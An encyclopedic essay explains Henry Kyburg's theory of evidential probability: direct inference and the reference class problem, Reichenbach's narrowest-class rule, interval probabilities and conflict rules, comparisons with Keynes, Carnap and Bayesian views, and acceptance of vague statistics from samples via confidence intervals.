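# Evidential probability: Kyburg's theory of reasoning from vague statistics to particular cases

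## From class statistics to a single case: the problem before Kyburg

Evidential probability is a theory of how to reason from statistics about groups to a probability for one particular case. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg (1928–2007) developed it from 1961 onward. He held that such a probability is an interval and depends on what a person knows about frequencies in the classes the case belongs to. Kyburg and Teng (2001), in *Evidential Probability*, trace the theory to the ideas that probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world and that the probability of a specific event should take into account everything one knows about that event. These ideas are in tension because frequencies are easiest to find for large, broadly defined classes, while everything one knows about an event tends to single it out from all others.

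### Direct inference

An urn holds 100 balls, 40 of them black. Someone draws a ball and keeps it in a closed hand. Nearly everyone will say that the probability that it is black is 0.4. The step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member is called *direct inference*. The class whose statistics one uses (here, the balls in the urn) is the *reference class*, and the property in question (being black) is the *target property*. The philosopher Paul Thorn gives the general form in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Let freq(T|R) be the share of the members of R that have property T. If freq(T|R) = r and c is a member of R, that is a reason to conclude that the probability that c has T is r.

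The premise that 40 of the balls are black states a fact about the urn, which holds whatever anyone believes. The conclusion is different because the ball in the hand is either black or not, and the number 0.4 applies to it only relative to a *body of knowledge*, the set of statements that someone accepts as evidence. The conclusion can therefore lapse when that body of knowledge grows, even if no premise turns out to be false. Suppose that 40 of the balls are large, that 24 of the large ones are black, and that the person holding the ball can feel that it is large. The frequency of black among large balls is 24/40 = 0.6, and 0.4 no longer looks like the right answer.

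The ball belonged to both classes from the start, which illustrates the *reference class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes, the target property may have a different frequency in each, and the frequencies alone don't determine which class is the right one. The English logician John Venn saw this in the nineteenth century. In a passage reprinted on the blog page *Useful Pages* (2014), he describes John Smith, a consumptive and a native of a northern climate, who therefore belongs to classes that overlap without either containing the other. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, uses the example of a neighbor's dog named Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has them would seem to be 0.05, but Flint is also a small-breed dog, a dachshund and a brown dog.

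Some philosophers treat the problem as a decisive objection to the view that direct inference has objectively right answers. Thorn replies that their arguments typically only describe the problem. He has a point, since a case can have many candidate classes even if some rule can choose among them. Those who believe in such a rule still have to show that there is one, and the debate continues. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish the difficulty of estimating one individual's probability from the problem that can arise when statistical and machine-learning tools make predictions about many individuals at once.

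### Reichenbach's rule

The classic rule comes from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who took probability statements to be about frequencies in sequences of events. On that view, a single event strictly has no probability. But people have to make decisions about single events (the next roll of the die, a storm tomorrow), so Reichenbach introduced a second notion, *weight*, which a statement about one event gets from a suitable reference class. The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of choosing a class for a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. Should one use the death rate among men of forty or among tubercular people? He chose "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." The usual reference for the rule is his *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

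Thorn splits the rule into two principles. First, if a case belongs to a class with a known frequency, that frequency gives a reason to assign the case the same probability, though further knowledge can defeat this reason. Second, a different frequency in a subclass that also contains the case defeats that reason. This handles the large ball, because the large balls are a subclass of the balls in the urn, and their frequency of 0.6 replaces 0.4.

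In *Computing Reference Classes* (online 2013), Loui applies the rule to baseball. He wants the probability that the New York Mets will win their next game. He knows that it is a home game, that Dwight Gooden will pitch and that Keith Hernandez will bat. He has the share of home games that the Mets win and the share that they win when Gooden pitches at home, but no figures on Hernandez. Home games with Gooden are the narrower of the two classes with statistics, so Loui uses the share of those games that the Mets win and ignores the fact that Hernandez will bat.

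The game also belongs to the class of games identical to it, which has only one member. This is the narrowest possible class, since it lies inside every other class to which the game belongs. The share of Mets victories in it is either 1 or 0, and anyone who knew which would not need a probability. If narrowness were the only criterion, we would therefore choose a class without useful statistics. The choice of class thus depends on the rule's other requirement, that the statistics be reliable or adequate.

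Reichenbach's rule does not define "adequate." Loui asks what to do if there has been only one home game with both Gooden and Hernandez. One win in one game is a statistic of a sort, but the rule does not settle whether adequate statistics require four such games or forty. A bettor who insists on plenty of data will use the record for all home games, a less demanding one will use the few games with both players, and the two may quote different odds from the same records.

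"Adequate" also can't just mean precise. Thorn describes a class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that live less than twelve years. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and by construction almost none of its members reach twelve, but nobody should conclude from this that Flint will die young. Kyburg was the first to notice this trick, in 1961. Later theorists have mostly dealt with it by restricting direct inference to "projectable" properties, roughly those that support generalization, without saying exactly which properties these are.

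### Overlapping classes

The rule also fails where two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that 50 of the balls in the urn are wooden and that 10 of those are black. The ball in the hand is both large and wooden. The frequency of black is 0.6 among large balls and 0.2 among wooden balls. We want the frequency among balls that are both, but the counts do not determine it. If ten balls are both large and wooden, all ten could be black, or none of them, without any change in the other figures.

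In *Objective Probability* (online 2013), Kyburg turns Reichenbach's rule into a procedure to show what happens to it here. We list every class to which the case is known to belong, with its frequency. We then strike out a class if another class on the list has a different frequency, unless the first is known to lie inside the second. The list for the ball is as follows.

| Class | Frequency of black | Result |
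|---|---|---|
| Balls in the urn | 0.4 | struck out: disagrees with both others and lies inside neither |
| Large balls | 0.6 | struck out: disagrees with wooden balls and does not lie inside them |
| Wooden balls | 0.2 | struck out: disagrees with large balls and does not lie inside them |

Nothing survives, and the ball has no probability of being black.

Reichenbach knew about such cases. Kyburg and Teng quote his remark that the calculus of probability cannot help with them, and add that the best the logician can do is to recommend gathering more data. That advice is little help to someone who has to decide now. In *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (online 2013), Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg imagine an agent with conflicting statistics about red berries and about soft berries. The agent could disregard the figures for soft berries if it knew that the red berries behind its other figures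 were all soft. It does not know this, and most people with two sets of statistics lack the same kind of information.

Thorn grants that Reichenbach's abstention keeps people from forming unjustified beliefs, but he finds it too strict. If the frequency is 0.4 in one class and 0.6 in the other, and no other relevant frequencies are known, it seems reasonable to him to conclude that the probability lies between the two. That may be reasonable, but it needs some principle of reasoning beyond arithmetic, because in the urn example the frequency among balls in both classes may lie well outside the two known figures.

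### Frequencies known only roughly

Every frequency so far has been a single number. That suits urns, but elsewhere people seldom know a frequency exactly. Kyburg asks whether his friend Sam will be at home after supper tonight. Someone who has known Sam for years has a fair idea of how often he goes to the movies on week-nights, even though tonight looks like a one-off event, for which many writers would rely on personal opinion. "Between 30% and 40%" might describe that idea accurately, while "35%" would be too precise. Statisticians do something similar, more carefully, with confidence intervals. Kyburg and Teng explain in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (online 2013) that statisticians use a sample to accept that a long-run frequency lies between a lower and an upper bound, with a small chance of being wrong.

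An interval such as [0.3, 0.4] shows how closely we know a frequency, which itself has a single definite value. Kyburg points out that with intervals we have at least some statistical knowledge about every property in every class, because any proportion lies in [0, 1].

That widest interval, [0, 1], represents total ignorance. It differs from a probability of one half, because saying that a frequency is 0.5 makes a claim about the world that a long enough count could refute. Every frequency lies in [0, 1], so saying that one does claims nothing. The class that contains only the next Mets game gets [0, 1], because all we know is that the share of wins in it is 0 or 1.

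Intervals also make adequacy a matter of degree. An interval of [0.3, 0.5] for home games is informative, [0, 1] for some narrower class is not, and intervals such as [0.1, 0.9], which Loui calls poor knowledge, fall in between. Kyburg's definition of probability had to settle how much a vague statistic about a narrow class should count against a precise one about a wide class.

### Keynes, Carnap and the Bayesians

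Other theorists did not start from frequencies. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes took probability to be a logical relation between propositions, in which evidence supports a conclusion to some degree, much as premises entail a conclusion in deductive logic, only more weakly. He denied that these degrees are always numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief, he held that for some pairs of probabilities one cannot even say which is greater. Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, illustrates the view: one may judge that a couple's next child is more likely to be a boy than a girl, but cannot compare the probability of a boy with the probability that General Electric stock will rise tomorrow. On this view, numbers are available only in special cases such as games of chance.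 Keynes made probability relative to evidence without claiming more precision than the evidence allows, but he offered no general method for determining how strong a given relation is. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey objected that he could not discern such relations and that other people disagreed about them.

Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate the probabilities that Keynes had left to insight. He assigned a starting weight to every complete description of a small world, then used the evidence to rule descriptions out. With four balls, each black or white, there are sixteen possible sequences of colors. If each sequence gets the weight 1/16, and the first three balls turn out black, white and black, two sequences remain with equal weight, so the probability that the fourth ball is black is 1/2. It would be 1/2 after any three balls, so nobody could learn from experience. Carnap therefore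 preferred to give equal weight to the five possible *totals* of black balls (none, one, two, three, four), 1/5 each, and to divide each share equally among the sequences with that total. After black, white and black, the sequence with a black fourth ball then has weight 3/60 and the one with a white fourth ball 2/60. The probability of black is 3/5, and after three black balls in a row it would be 4/5.

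Other weightings also allow evidence to change the probabilities. Carnap found infinitely many, and he later described a family of them with a parameter λ that controls how slowly evidence takes effect. If k colors are possible, and s_j of the first s balls have color j, the probability that the next one has it is (s_j + λ/k)/(s + λ). With three colors and six black balls among the first ten, λ = 3 gives 7/13, or about 0.54, while λ = 30 gives 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* reports the objection that any particular λ is arbitrary, which is hard to reconcile with calling the result logic. The probabilities also depend on vocabulary. By Carnap's preferred method, the initial probability that four balls are all white is 1/5 if the alternatives are blue and white, but 1/15 if one distinguishes dark blue from light blue. Kyburg nevertheless shared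 Carnap's conviction that the evidence, not the person who has it, should determine the probability.

Subjective Bayesians drop that requirement. For Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which bets can measure. Someone who would buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain. Some combinations of degrees expose a person to a guaranteed loss. If A and B cannot both happen, and a person prices a ticket on each at 30 cents but a ticket on "A or B" at 50 cents, an opponent can sell this person the first two tickets for 60 cents, buy the third for 50, and keep 10 cents whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. People whose degrees of belief obey the probability calculus avoid such losses. The only other constraint orthodox Bayesians impose is a rule for changing degrees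 of belief.

The rule is *conditionalization*. On learning T, and nothing stronger, one sets the new probability of S to the old probability of "S and T" divided by the old probability of T, provided that the latter is not zero:

P_new(S) = P_old(S and T) / P_old(T)

Suppose a person's degrees of belief match the counts in the urn. The probability that the ball is large is 0.40, and the probability that it is both large and black is 0.24. When the person feels by touch that the ball is large, the probability that it is black becomes 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. Reichenbach's rule gives the same value.

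If the ball turns out to be wooden as well, Reichenbach has no answer, but a Bayesian always has one as long as the old probabilities cover the case. Two people might both give probability 0.10 to a ball that is large and wooden, in line with the ten such balls in the urn. If one of them gives 0.05 to a ball that is large, wooden and black, and the other gives 0.08, their probabilities that a large wooden ball is black will be 0.5 and 0.8. Both sets of beliefs fit every count anyone has made, and neither person has broken a rule, so the difference comes entirely from opinion.

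Even so, Loui doubts that Bayesians avoid choosing a reference class. Those who want experience to shape their probabilities must decide which experience to use: the record of home games, of home games that Gooden pitched, or of games in which Hernandez batted. These samples differ in size and may give different probabilities for the same game.

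## Probability as an interval fixed by what is known: Kyburg's theory, 1961 to 1974

Kyburg set out his theory in two books, *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961) and *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974). Loui describes the 1961 definitions as a solution to the problems that led Carnap to Bayesianism, and the 1974 book as the complete presentation. Kyburg combined Reichenbach's reliance on frequencies with Carnap's reliance on the evidence alone, and gave up the assumption that the probability of a statement is a single number. At the time he called such probabilities "epistemological," as in his article *Epistemological probability* (1971), and the name "evidential probability" came later.

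In *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (online 2013), Kyburg argues that using single numbers as probabilities can commit people to more than they know. Suppose someone with no evidence about the colors of some balls gives probability 0.01 to the first ball's being purple, and 0.02 to the second's being purple if the first is. Suppose this person also treats the draws as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. The expected long-run share of purple balls is then 0.01. The probability that the first two balls are both purple is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is also the expected square of that share. The variance is therefore 0.0002 − 0.01² = 0.0001, and the standard deviation is 0.01. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one hundredth of the probability can lie ten or more standard deviations from the mean. So before seeing any of the balls, the person has to be at least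 99% sure that no more than 11% will be purple in the long run.

### The definition

Kyburg's theory assigns a probability to a statement S relative to a body of knowledge K, written Prob(S, K) = [p, q]. It does so when four conditions hold for some object x, some class y and some property z:

1. K contains "S if and only if x is a z."
2. K contains "x is a y."
3. K contains "the proportion of y's that are z's lies in [p, q]."
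4. Relative to K, x is a *random member* of y with respect to z.

*In Defence of Intervals* (Kyburg, 1988) gives the example of an urn of numbered balls, some of them zinc. We know that between 60% and 70% of the zinc balls are red and that ball 14 is zinc. Here S is "ball 14 is red," x is ball 14, the reference class y is the class of zinc balls, and the target property z is being red. If the fourth condition also holds, the probability that ball 14 is red is [0.6, 0.7].

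The first condition is trivial in this example but matters a great deal elsewhere. The third must use the narrowest interval that K supports for each class, because anyone who knows that the proportion lies in [0.6, 0.7] also knows that it lies in [0.5, 0.9]. The first three conditions do not solve the reference class problem. Ball 14 may also be heavy, and K may contain statistics on heavy balls too, so the fourth condition has to pick out the right class.

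### What "random" means

For Kyburg, ball 14 is a random member of the zinc balls with respect to being red if K provides no better class for judging its color. Whether it is random therefore depends as much on what K leaves out as on what it contains. In ordinary use, "random" describes a process, such as shuffling cards or drawing a ball blindfold, but nobody draws anything from Kyburg's urn. The urn represents what someone knows at a moment, and Kyburg stresses that the model is static.

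Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it. A bystander knows only that this was an ordinary toss. For the bystander, the toss is a random member of the class of tosses with respect to landing heads, and the probability of heads is an interval close to one half. A second person has peeked and seen heads, and so knows that the toss also belongs to the class of tosses that landed heads, in which the frequency of heads is 1. For the second person, the toss is no longer a random member of the class of tosses, even though the physical situation is the same for both people.

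Someone who has no idea how a ball was chosen may treat it as a random member of its class in this sense, even if the person who chose it secretly favors red ones. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (online 2013), Kyburg allows that information about how a ball was singled out can make other statistics relevant, but only if that information is in K. The theory does not require a statistician to have evidence of fair selection before drawing any conclusion.

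### Statements that share a truth value

The first condition lets statistics about one subject determine the probability of a statement about another. Kyburg imagines that he is about to toss a 1979 U.S. quarter and will choose chocolate ice cream if and only if it lands tails. He also knows that it will land heads if and only if it does not land tails. He then knows that four statements are either all true or all false: that this coin will land heads, that the 1979 quarter will land heads, that tails will not come up, and that he will not choose chocolate. By the *equivalence condition*, if K contains "S if and only if T," then S and T have the same probability, so all four statements have the same probability. The condition requires much less than logical equivalence. The coin and the ice cream are linked only because K contains the link, which would disappear if Kyburg decided to choose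 his ice cream some other way.

Under this condition, the statement about ice cream gets a probability from statistics on coins even if K contains no record of Kyburg's desserts. If K does contain such a record, it also bears on the coin, and the two sets of statistics may conflict. The condition therefore makes more statistics available but also creates more conflicts for the rules to resolve.

It also supports the claim that every statement has a probability based on statistics. Kyburg points out that any statement can take the form "x is a z." For instance, saying that three things stand in a certain relation amounts to saying that the triple of them belongs to a certain set. If K contains no better statistics for a statement, its probability is [0, 1], since every proportion lies in that interval.

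Many writers would exclude unique events from probability. Kyburg quotes Louis Narens, who held that the uncertainties of business and war differ from those of games because nobody can repeat the "experiment." Kyburg replies that nobody can repeat a particular coin toss either, since it happens at one time and place. We count it as one of many because we have learned that the time, the place and the choice of coin don't affect how often heads comes up. Someone who knew the coin's momentum and its distance from the table could predict the result, but we sensibly say "one half" when we lack those facts. Kyburg reasons the same way about whether Sam will be home tonight. A good Western at the movies or a chemistry examination tomorrow would matter, but Kyburg does not accept the possibility of such influences as an excuse for guessing wildly.

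This reply shows that an event's uniqueness alone does not prevent us from using statistics, but the statistics may not be informative. For some wars and business ventures the interval may be close to [0, 1], and then the claim that every statement has a probability is little help to anyone who has to act.

### When two intervals conflict

Two intervals *conflict* when neither contains the other, even if they overlap. One interval is *stronger* than another if it lies inside it. With these two notions, Kyburg can say when a case is a random member of a class. A class is out of the running if it conflicts with another class to which the case belongs, unless K places the first class inside the second. Among the classes that remain, the one with the strongest interval gives the probability. (Later versions of the theory add other ways to win a conflict.)

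Loui illustrates the rules with the same Mets game as before. The intervals are for the share of games that the Mets win.

| One class | Another class | Interval to use |
|---|---|---|
| Home games with Gooden and Hernandez: [0, 1] | Home games: [0.3, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.5] |
| Home games with Gooden and Hernandez: [0.1, 0.6] | Home games: [0.4, 0.8] | [0.1, 0.6] |
| Home games: [0.4, 0.8] | Games with Hernandez: [0.3, 0.7] | neither |

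In the first row, the interval for the narrower class contains the whole interval for the wider one. The narrower class therefore gives no reason to distrust the figures for all home games, and we use those figures because they are more precise. In the second row, the narrower class does give such a reason, because the Mets win at most 60% of the home games with both players, while the figures for all home games allow up to 80%. Using the wider class would ignore this difference, so we use the narrower class, although its interval is 0.5 wide and the other is only 0.4 wide.

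Loui notes that Kyburg doesn't use [0.4, 0.6], the overlap of the two intervals in the second row. This is because the intervals describe different frequencies. The Mets could win 70% of their home games and only 20% of those with both players, and both intervals would be correct.

The rule behind the first row also keeps the class that contains only the next game from displacing all the others. Otherwise, as Thorn observes, such one-member classes would defeat every interesting direct inference. Kyburg avoids this partly by requiring that what we know of a share be stated as an interval. The set of the two possible shares, 0 and 1, would conflict with the figures for home games, since neither number lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but the interval [0, 1] contains every other interval and so conflicts with none. In Thorn's example, a quarter of Californians have a university degree, and we know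 only that the share among southern Californians lies in [0.1, 0.4]. We may then use the figure of a quarter for a particular southern Californian.

Representing probabilities only as intervals discards some knowledge. In *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, Kyburg mentions a coin biased two to one, either toward heads or toward tails. We know the coin is not fair, but the interval [1/3, 2/3] includes one half. He accepts this because intervals are the sort of thing people can plausibly claim to know.

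The third row is the case of overlapping classes, for which Kyburg's theory gives an answer and Reichenbach's did not. The game also belongs to the class of home games in which Hernandez bats. If all we know about the proportion of wins in that class is that it lies in [0, 1], this interval conflicts with neither of the others, and the probability of a win is [0, 1]. The large wooden ball from the previous section has the same probability of being black. Kyburg's answer is tidier than having none because it states our ignorance explicitly, but it is no more useful to a bettor.

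It also means that a small change in the statistics can have a large effect. Kyburg supposes that the share of red balls lies in [0.499, 0.502] among zinc balls and in [0.499, 0.501] among heavy balls, and that we know nothing about balls that are both. The second interval lies inside the first, so a heavy zinc ball has probability [0.499, 0.501] of being red. He then changes the first interval to [0.498, 0.501] and says that the two now conflict, but the new interval still contains the second. An interval of [0.497, 0.500] would conflict with the second, and the probability would then widen to [0, 1].

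Kyburg has two responses. The first is to round to two decimal places, after which both classes give 0.50. But rounding only moves the places where such jumps occur, and Kyburg admits that a principled way of rounding has yet to be worked out. The second is that anyone who needs the third decimal should take the conflict as a sign that they need more direct evidence. This is reasonable advice, but like Reichenbach's, it assumes that there is time to gather data.

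The preference for strong intervals also determines the probabilities of some compound statements. Suppose that 20% to 30% of the balls in an urn are red and that 40% to 60% are light, meaning under half a kilogram. Then 70% to 80% are not red. "Ball 14 is not red and ball 27 is light" is true if the pair (14, 27) belongs to the class of pairs whose first ball is not red and whose second is light. Between 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% and 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all pairs belong to this class, so the statement's probability is [0.28, 0.48].

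Kyburg gives the same answer for the probability that a single ball, number 17, is both non-red and light. The pair (17, 17) belongs to the narrower class of pairs in which a ball is paired with itself, but he says that we know nothing about the frequency there. In fact, at least 10% of the balls must be both non-red and light, because 70% and 40% add up to 110%, and at most 60% can be. But the interval [0.1, 0.6] contains [0.28, 0.48], so the two do not conflict and his answer stands. He insists that this is plain computation and does not assume that color and weight are independent. Loui, writing about a similar product of two classes, says that it "embeds a kind of independence assumption." Loui seems right about the effect, since a person who knows nothing about a connection between color and weight ends up with the interval that independence would give.

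### What the interval means

For Kyburg, the interval [0.6, 0.7] for ball 14 means that the proportion of red balls among the zinc ones is between 0.6 and 0.7. It also limits what a rational person may do. It would be irrational to pay more than 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if ball 14 is red, or to sell one for less than 60 cents. He sees no grounds for criticizing prices in between.

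Kyburg prefers not to read the interval as a range of permitted degrees of belief, though that reading is natural and would make both 0.63 and 0.68 acceptable. He doubts that real numbers can or should measure partial beliefs. It doesn't trouble him that people's actual beliefs break the rules of probability, because his theory concerns how they ought to reason. The Bayesian argument from guaranteed losses doesn't persuade him either. Someone who buys a ticket on ball 14 for 70 cents and sells another for 60 will lose 10 cents whatever the ball's color. Kyburg agrees that this is irrational, but he says it is irrational because the loss is certain, and that uncertainty has nothing to do with it.

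The interval is not an estimate of an unknown true probability. The proportion of red among the zinc balls has one true value, unknown to us, but it is a property of the class. Kyburg notes that the only frequency that can apply directly to a single case, such as one ball, is 1 or 0. The theory has no further quantity for the interval to approximate. If a new sample narrows the interval to [0.64, 0.66], the earlier interval was still correct relative to what we knew before.

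A person who wants a single number has to assume something the evidence does not supply. Kyburg would rather disregard something he knows, such as that Jane is tossing the coin and that it is Tuesday. Critics have complained that an interval merely replaces one artificially precise number with two. Kyburg answers that the alternatives need even more numbers. A Bayesian representing beliefs about a series of tosses must specify a whole distribution over the possible results.

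### A classical function inside the intervals

The ordinary rules of probability do not carry over to intervals unchanged. If S has probability [p, q], then "not S" has probability [1 − q, 1 − p], but adding the endpoints of two intervals can give too wide an interval for a disjunction. Suppose that a die favors the one at the expense of the two, or the two at the expense of the one, by at most 0.05. The frequency of each then lies between about 0.12 and 0.22, and adding the endpoints would give roughly [0.23, 0.43] for "one or two." But whatever one face gains the other loses, so the frequency of "one or two" is exactly 1/3. Kyburg uses a die of this kind to show that the probability of a disjunction can be much more precise than the probabilities of its parts.

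The intervals nevertheless fit together. Kyburg credits the following result to his two books. Take any finite set of statements and any body of knowledge K. There is a function B that obeys the classical axioms of probability and satisfies

B(S) ∈ Prob(S, K) for every statement S in the set.

He states it on the assumption that the distributions compatible with K form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also compatible with K. A person could therefore use B as a guide to betting, stay within every interval, and avoid combinations of bets that guarantee a loss. There are usually many such functions, and the theory gives no rule for choosing among them. The result also covers only one body of knowledge at a time. When K grows, there may be no function that fits the old intervals and, once conditionalized, also fits the new ones.

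### Does the evidence leave any choice?

The theory allows exactly one interval for a given statement and a given K. The philosopher Isaac Levi calls such views "necessitarian," and Kyburg accepts the description. This makes the theory open to the charge that it is too rigid, since reasonable people who have seen the same evidence often disagree about what to expect. Ramsey thought they were entitled to disagree, as long as each was consistent.

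Kyburg holds that probability is objective in the way that logic is. *Objective Probability* compares it to logical consequence, which depends on the premises and not on what the people who accept them want. People with different bodies of knowledge will have different probabilities, which accounts for some of the disagreement. The theory fixes the interval but leaves some freedom in how to act on it. With an interval of [0.6, 0.7], the price set on a ticket that pays one dollar can vary by ten cents, and with [0, 1] it can vary by the whole dollar.

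He also thinks the permissive alternative has a worse problem. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, then almost any decision is rational, because some acceptable set of beliefs will support it. Bayesians often reply that shared evidence brings people's opinions together. De Finetti proved that if two people regard the same trials as exchangeable, and neither starts from extreme probabilities of 0 or 1, enough trials will bring their predictions as close as one likes. But Kyburg points out that for any number of trials, there are starting opinions far enough apart to leave the two people in serious disagreement afterward. Suppose a coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses. Someone whose initial opinion carries the weight of 10,000 tosses with 9,000 heads will still put the probability of heads at 9,050/10,100, or about 0.9.

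This is a fair criticism of the view that anything consistent goes, but the comparison with logic holds only if people can apply the rules. Kyburg later conceded in *The Reference Class* (1983, online 2022) that the 1974 system fell short here. He wrote that it had been hard, in examples and applications, to be sure of having found the right reference class, and he simplified the definition of randomness. Until then, a critic could say of his intervals what Ramsey had said of Keynes's logical relations, that people were supposed to see them and often could not. The answer also assumes that people with the same evidence will have the same statistics in K, which requires an equally objective rule for accepting vague statistics from samples.

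## How vague statistics are accepted from samples

Kyburg's intervals depend on statistics that K already contains, such as the share of red balls among the zinc ones. People can seldom count a whole class, so most of these statistics come from samples. Kyburg also uses direct inference for this step, with the sample as the particular case.

### From the sample to the class

In *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008) give the example of someone who draws a ball from an urn 100 times, returning it each time, and gets white 62 times. A sample is *representative* if its share of white balls is within 0.1 of the urn's share. If the urn's share is r, the standard deviation of the sample's share is √(r(1 − r)/100). This is never more than 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 is at least two standard deviations. So whatever the urn contains, about 95% or more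 of all samples of 100 are representative. If K provides no better class for judging this sample, the probability that it is representative is [0.95, 1].

Since 62% of the draws were white, the sample is representative if and only if between 52% and 72% of the balls in the urn are white. By the equivalence condition, the two statements therefore have the same probability. The *acceptance level* is the probability a statement must reach to enter a body of knowledge. If the statement's probability is an interval, the lower end must reach that level. With an acceptance level of 0.95, we may accept that the urn's share of white balls lies in [0.52, 0.72] and then use this as a statistic about the urn.

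More knowledge can undo the inference. Someone who knows that exactly half the balls are white also knows that this sample is not representative, because 0.62 differs from 0.5 by more than 0.1.

According to Haenni and colleagues, the theory treats a sample as random by default, as long as tests for bias find none. This is their answer to the objection that nobody has shown the sample to be random. They add that anyone who could directly observe that a sample was representative would already know what was in the urn and would not need to infer it. This is a good answer to someone who demands proof that the sample is representative, but a weaker one to someone who only asks how the balls were drawn, since one can find that out without knowing the urn's contents.

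The same reasoning applies to a coin that lands heads 4,600 times in 10,000 tosses. The standard deviation of the share of heads is at most √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005. In about 95% of sequences of 10,000 tosses, the share of heads is within 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.0098, of the coin's long-run frequency of heads. We may therefore accept at the 95% level that this frequency lies in [0.450, 0.470]. With 46 heads in 100 tosses, the standard deviation and the width of the interval are both ten times as large.

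| Heads | Interval at the 95% level | Interval at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| 46 of 100 | [0.362, 0.558] | [0.331, 0.589] |
| 4,600 of 10,000 | [0.450, 0.470] | [0.447, 0.473] |

Many other intervals also reach the 95% level. Some, such as [0.40, 0.50], follow from the interval in the table because they contain it. But "at least 0.452" and "at most 0.468" each reach the level on their own. Combining them gives [0.452, 0.468], which is narrower than the interval in the table but has a probability of only about 0.90. The statistic to use is the narrowest single interval that reaches the level.

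The width of the interval thus reflects how much evidence there is, which a single number does not. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, discusses Charles Sanders Peirce's example of a bag of red and black beans. If half the beans in a sample are red, a sample of 1,000 supports an interval of about [0.469, 0.531] at the 95% level, while a sample of two supports an interval of about [0.013, 0.987]. Following a suggestion of Kyburg's, Peden measures the amount of relevant evidence as 1 minus the interval's width, which gives about 0.94 for the large sample and 0.03 for the small one.

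### Confidence intervals and Fisher's argument

The vague statistics accepted from samples are confidence intervals. Kyburg describes how they work in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (online 2013). For each possible long-run frequency, the statistician picks a range of sample results that would occur at least 95% of the time. After seeing the actual result, she keeps every frequency whose range includes it.

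On the classical view, 95% describes the procedure, which gives an interval containing the true frequency at least 95% of the time. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of classical testing theory, insisted that such procedures assign no probability to a hypothesis. So a statistician who has just computed [0.450, 0.470] is not entitled to say that the coin's frequency probably lies in that interval. Kyburg likes the statistician Allan Birnbaum's remark that it is easy to avoid saying this but very hard not to think it.

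Kyburg allows a long-run frequency, such as 95%, to serve as the probability for a particular sample only if the body of knowledge K contains no better reference class for judging that sample. In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (online 2013), he warns that a long-run frequency is not yet a probability for the case at hand. Samples raise the reference class problem too, and the choice of class can be controversial, for instance in epidemiology.

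The British statistician Ronald Fisher had already tried to derive probabilities for hypotheses from direct inference, using what he called the *fiducial argument*. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ, and a single observation gives 10. The difference between μ and an observation is normally distributed around zero whatever μ is, and 68% of observations fall within 1 of μ. Fisher concluded that μ has a 0.68 probability of lying between 9 and 11, without assuming any probabilities for μ beforehand.

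Haenni and colleagues explain that Fisher required total ignorance of any competing statistical law that applied to the case. Kyburg's definition of a random member turns this requirement into a condition on K. The Bayesians Dennis Lindley and I. J. Good thought that Fisher had tacitly assumed a prior distribution for μ. Fisher also wanted to use his results as priors in later Bayesian calculations, but using the fiducial probabilities from a first sample as priors for a second can give a different answer from applying the fiducial argument to both samples together. Kyburg's version avoids this problem, but Haenni and colleagues point out that its probabilities often can't be used in further Bayesian calculations.

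Kyburg and Fisher both accepted Bayes' theorem where the statistics support it. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (online 2015), Kyburg quotes Fisher's view that the method can be used when there is exact prior knowledge. Suppose we know that an urn was picked at random from a thousand, of which 999 contain 50% white balls and one contains 62%. A sample with 62 white balls in 100 is about 18 times as likely to come from the 62% urn as from any particular one of the others. But because there are 999 others, the probability that the chosen urn contains 50% white balls is still about 98%. It would be a mistake to accept that its proportion of white balls lies in [0.52, 0.72], because K contains better statistics about how such samples arise.

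### Evidence and practical certainties

Accepting a statement means adding it to what one knows and using it as a premise, not just giving it a high probability. Kyburg saw that this requires two bodies of knowledge, the *evidence* and the *practical certainties*. If there were only one, an accepted statement would have probability 1 relative to it, and no later evidence could remove the statement. A statement becomes a practical certainty if its probability relative to the evidence reaches the acceptance level, and it loses that status if new evidence lowers its probability below that level. People base their decisions on the practical certainties.

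Kyburg makes the level of probability required for acceptance depend on the stakes. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that to believe a statement fully is to act as if it were true whenever its truth matters. Isaac Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser objected that nobody would do this for any statement about the world, since one can always imagine a bet that risks one's life for a paltry prize. In *Full Belief*, Kyburg keeps Braithwaite's idea but limits it to a range of stakes. Suppose Sam and Sally each have $100 and nothing smaller than a dollar, so neither can risk more than $99 to win $1. The best terms for betting against a statement are then to risk $1 to win $99. If the statement's probability p exceeds 0.99, the expected gain, 99(1 − p) − p dollars, is negative. No bet against the statement is worth taking, so Sam and Sally may as well treat it as true.

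The ratio of the stakes matters, not their size. Kyburg imagines a drug that works against a disease that is nearly always fatal in humans but rarely in pigs. The probability that the drug is safe is 0.8 for both. Most people would give it to sick children but not to sick pigs. Although much more is at stake with the children, they also have much more to gain relative to what they risk.

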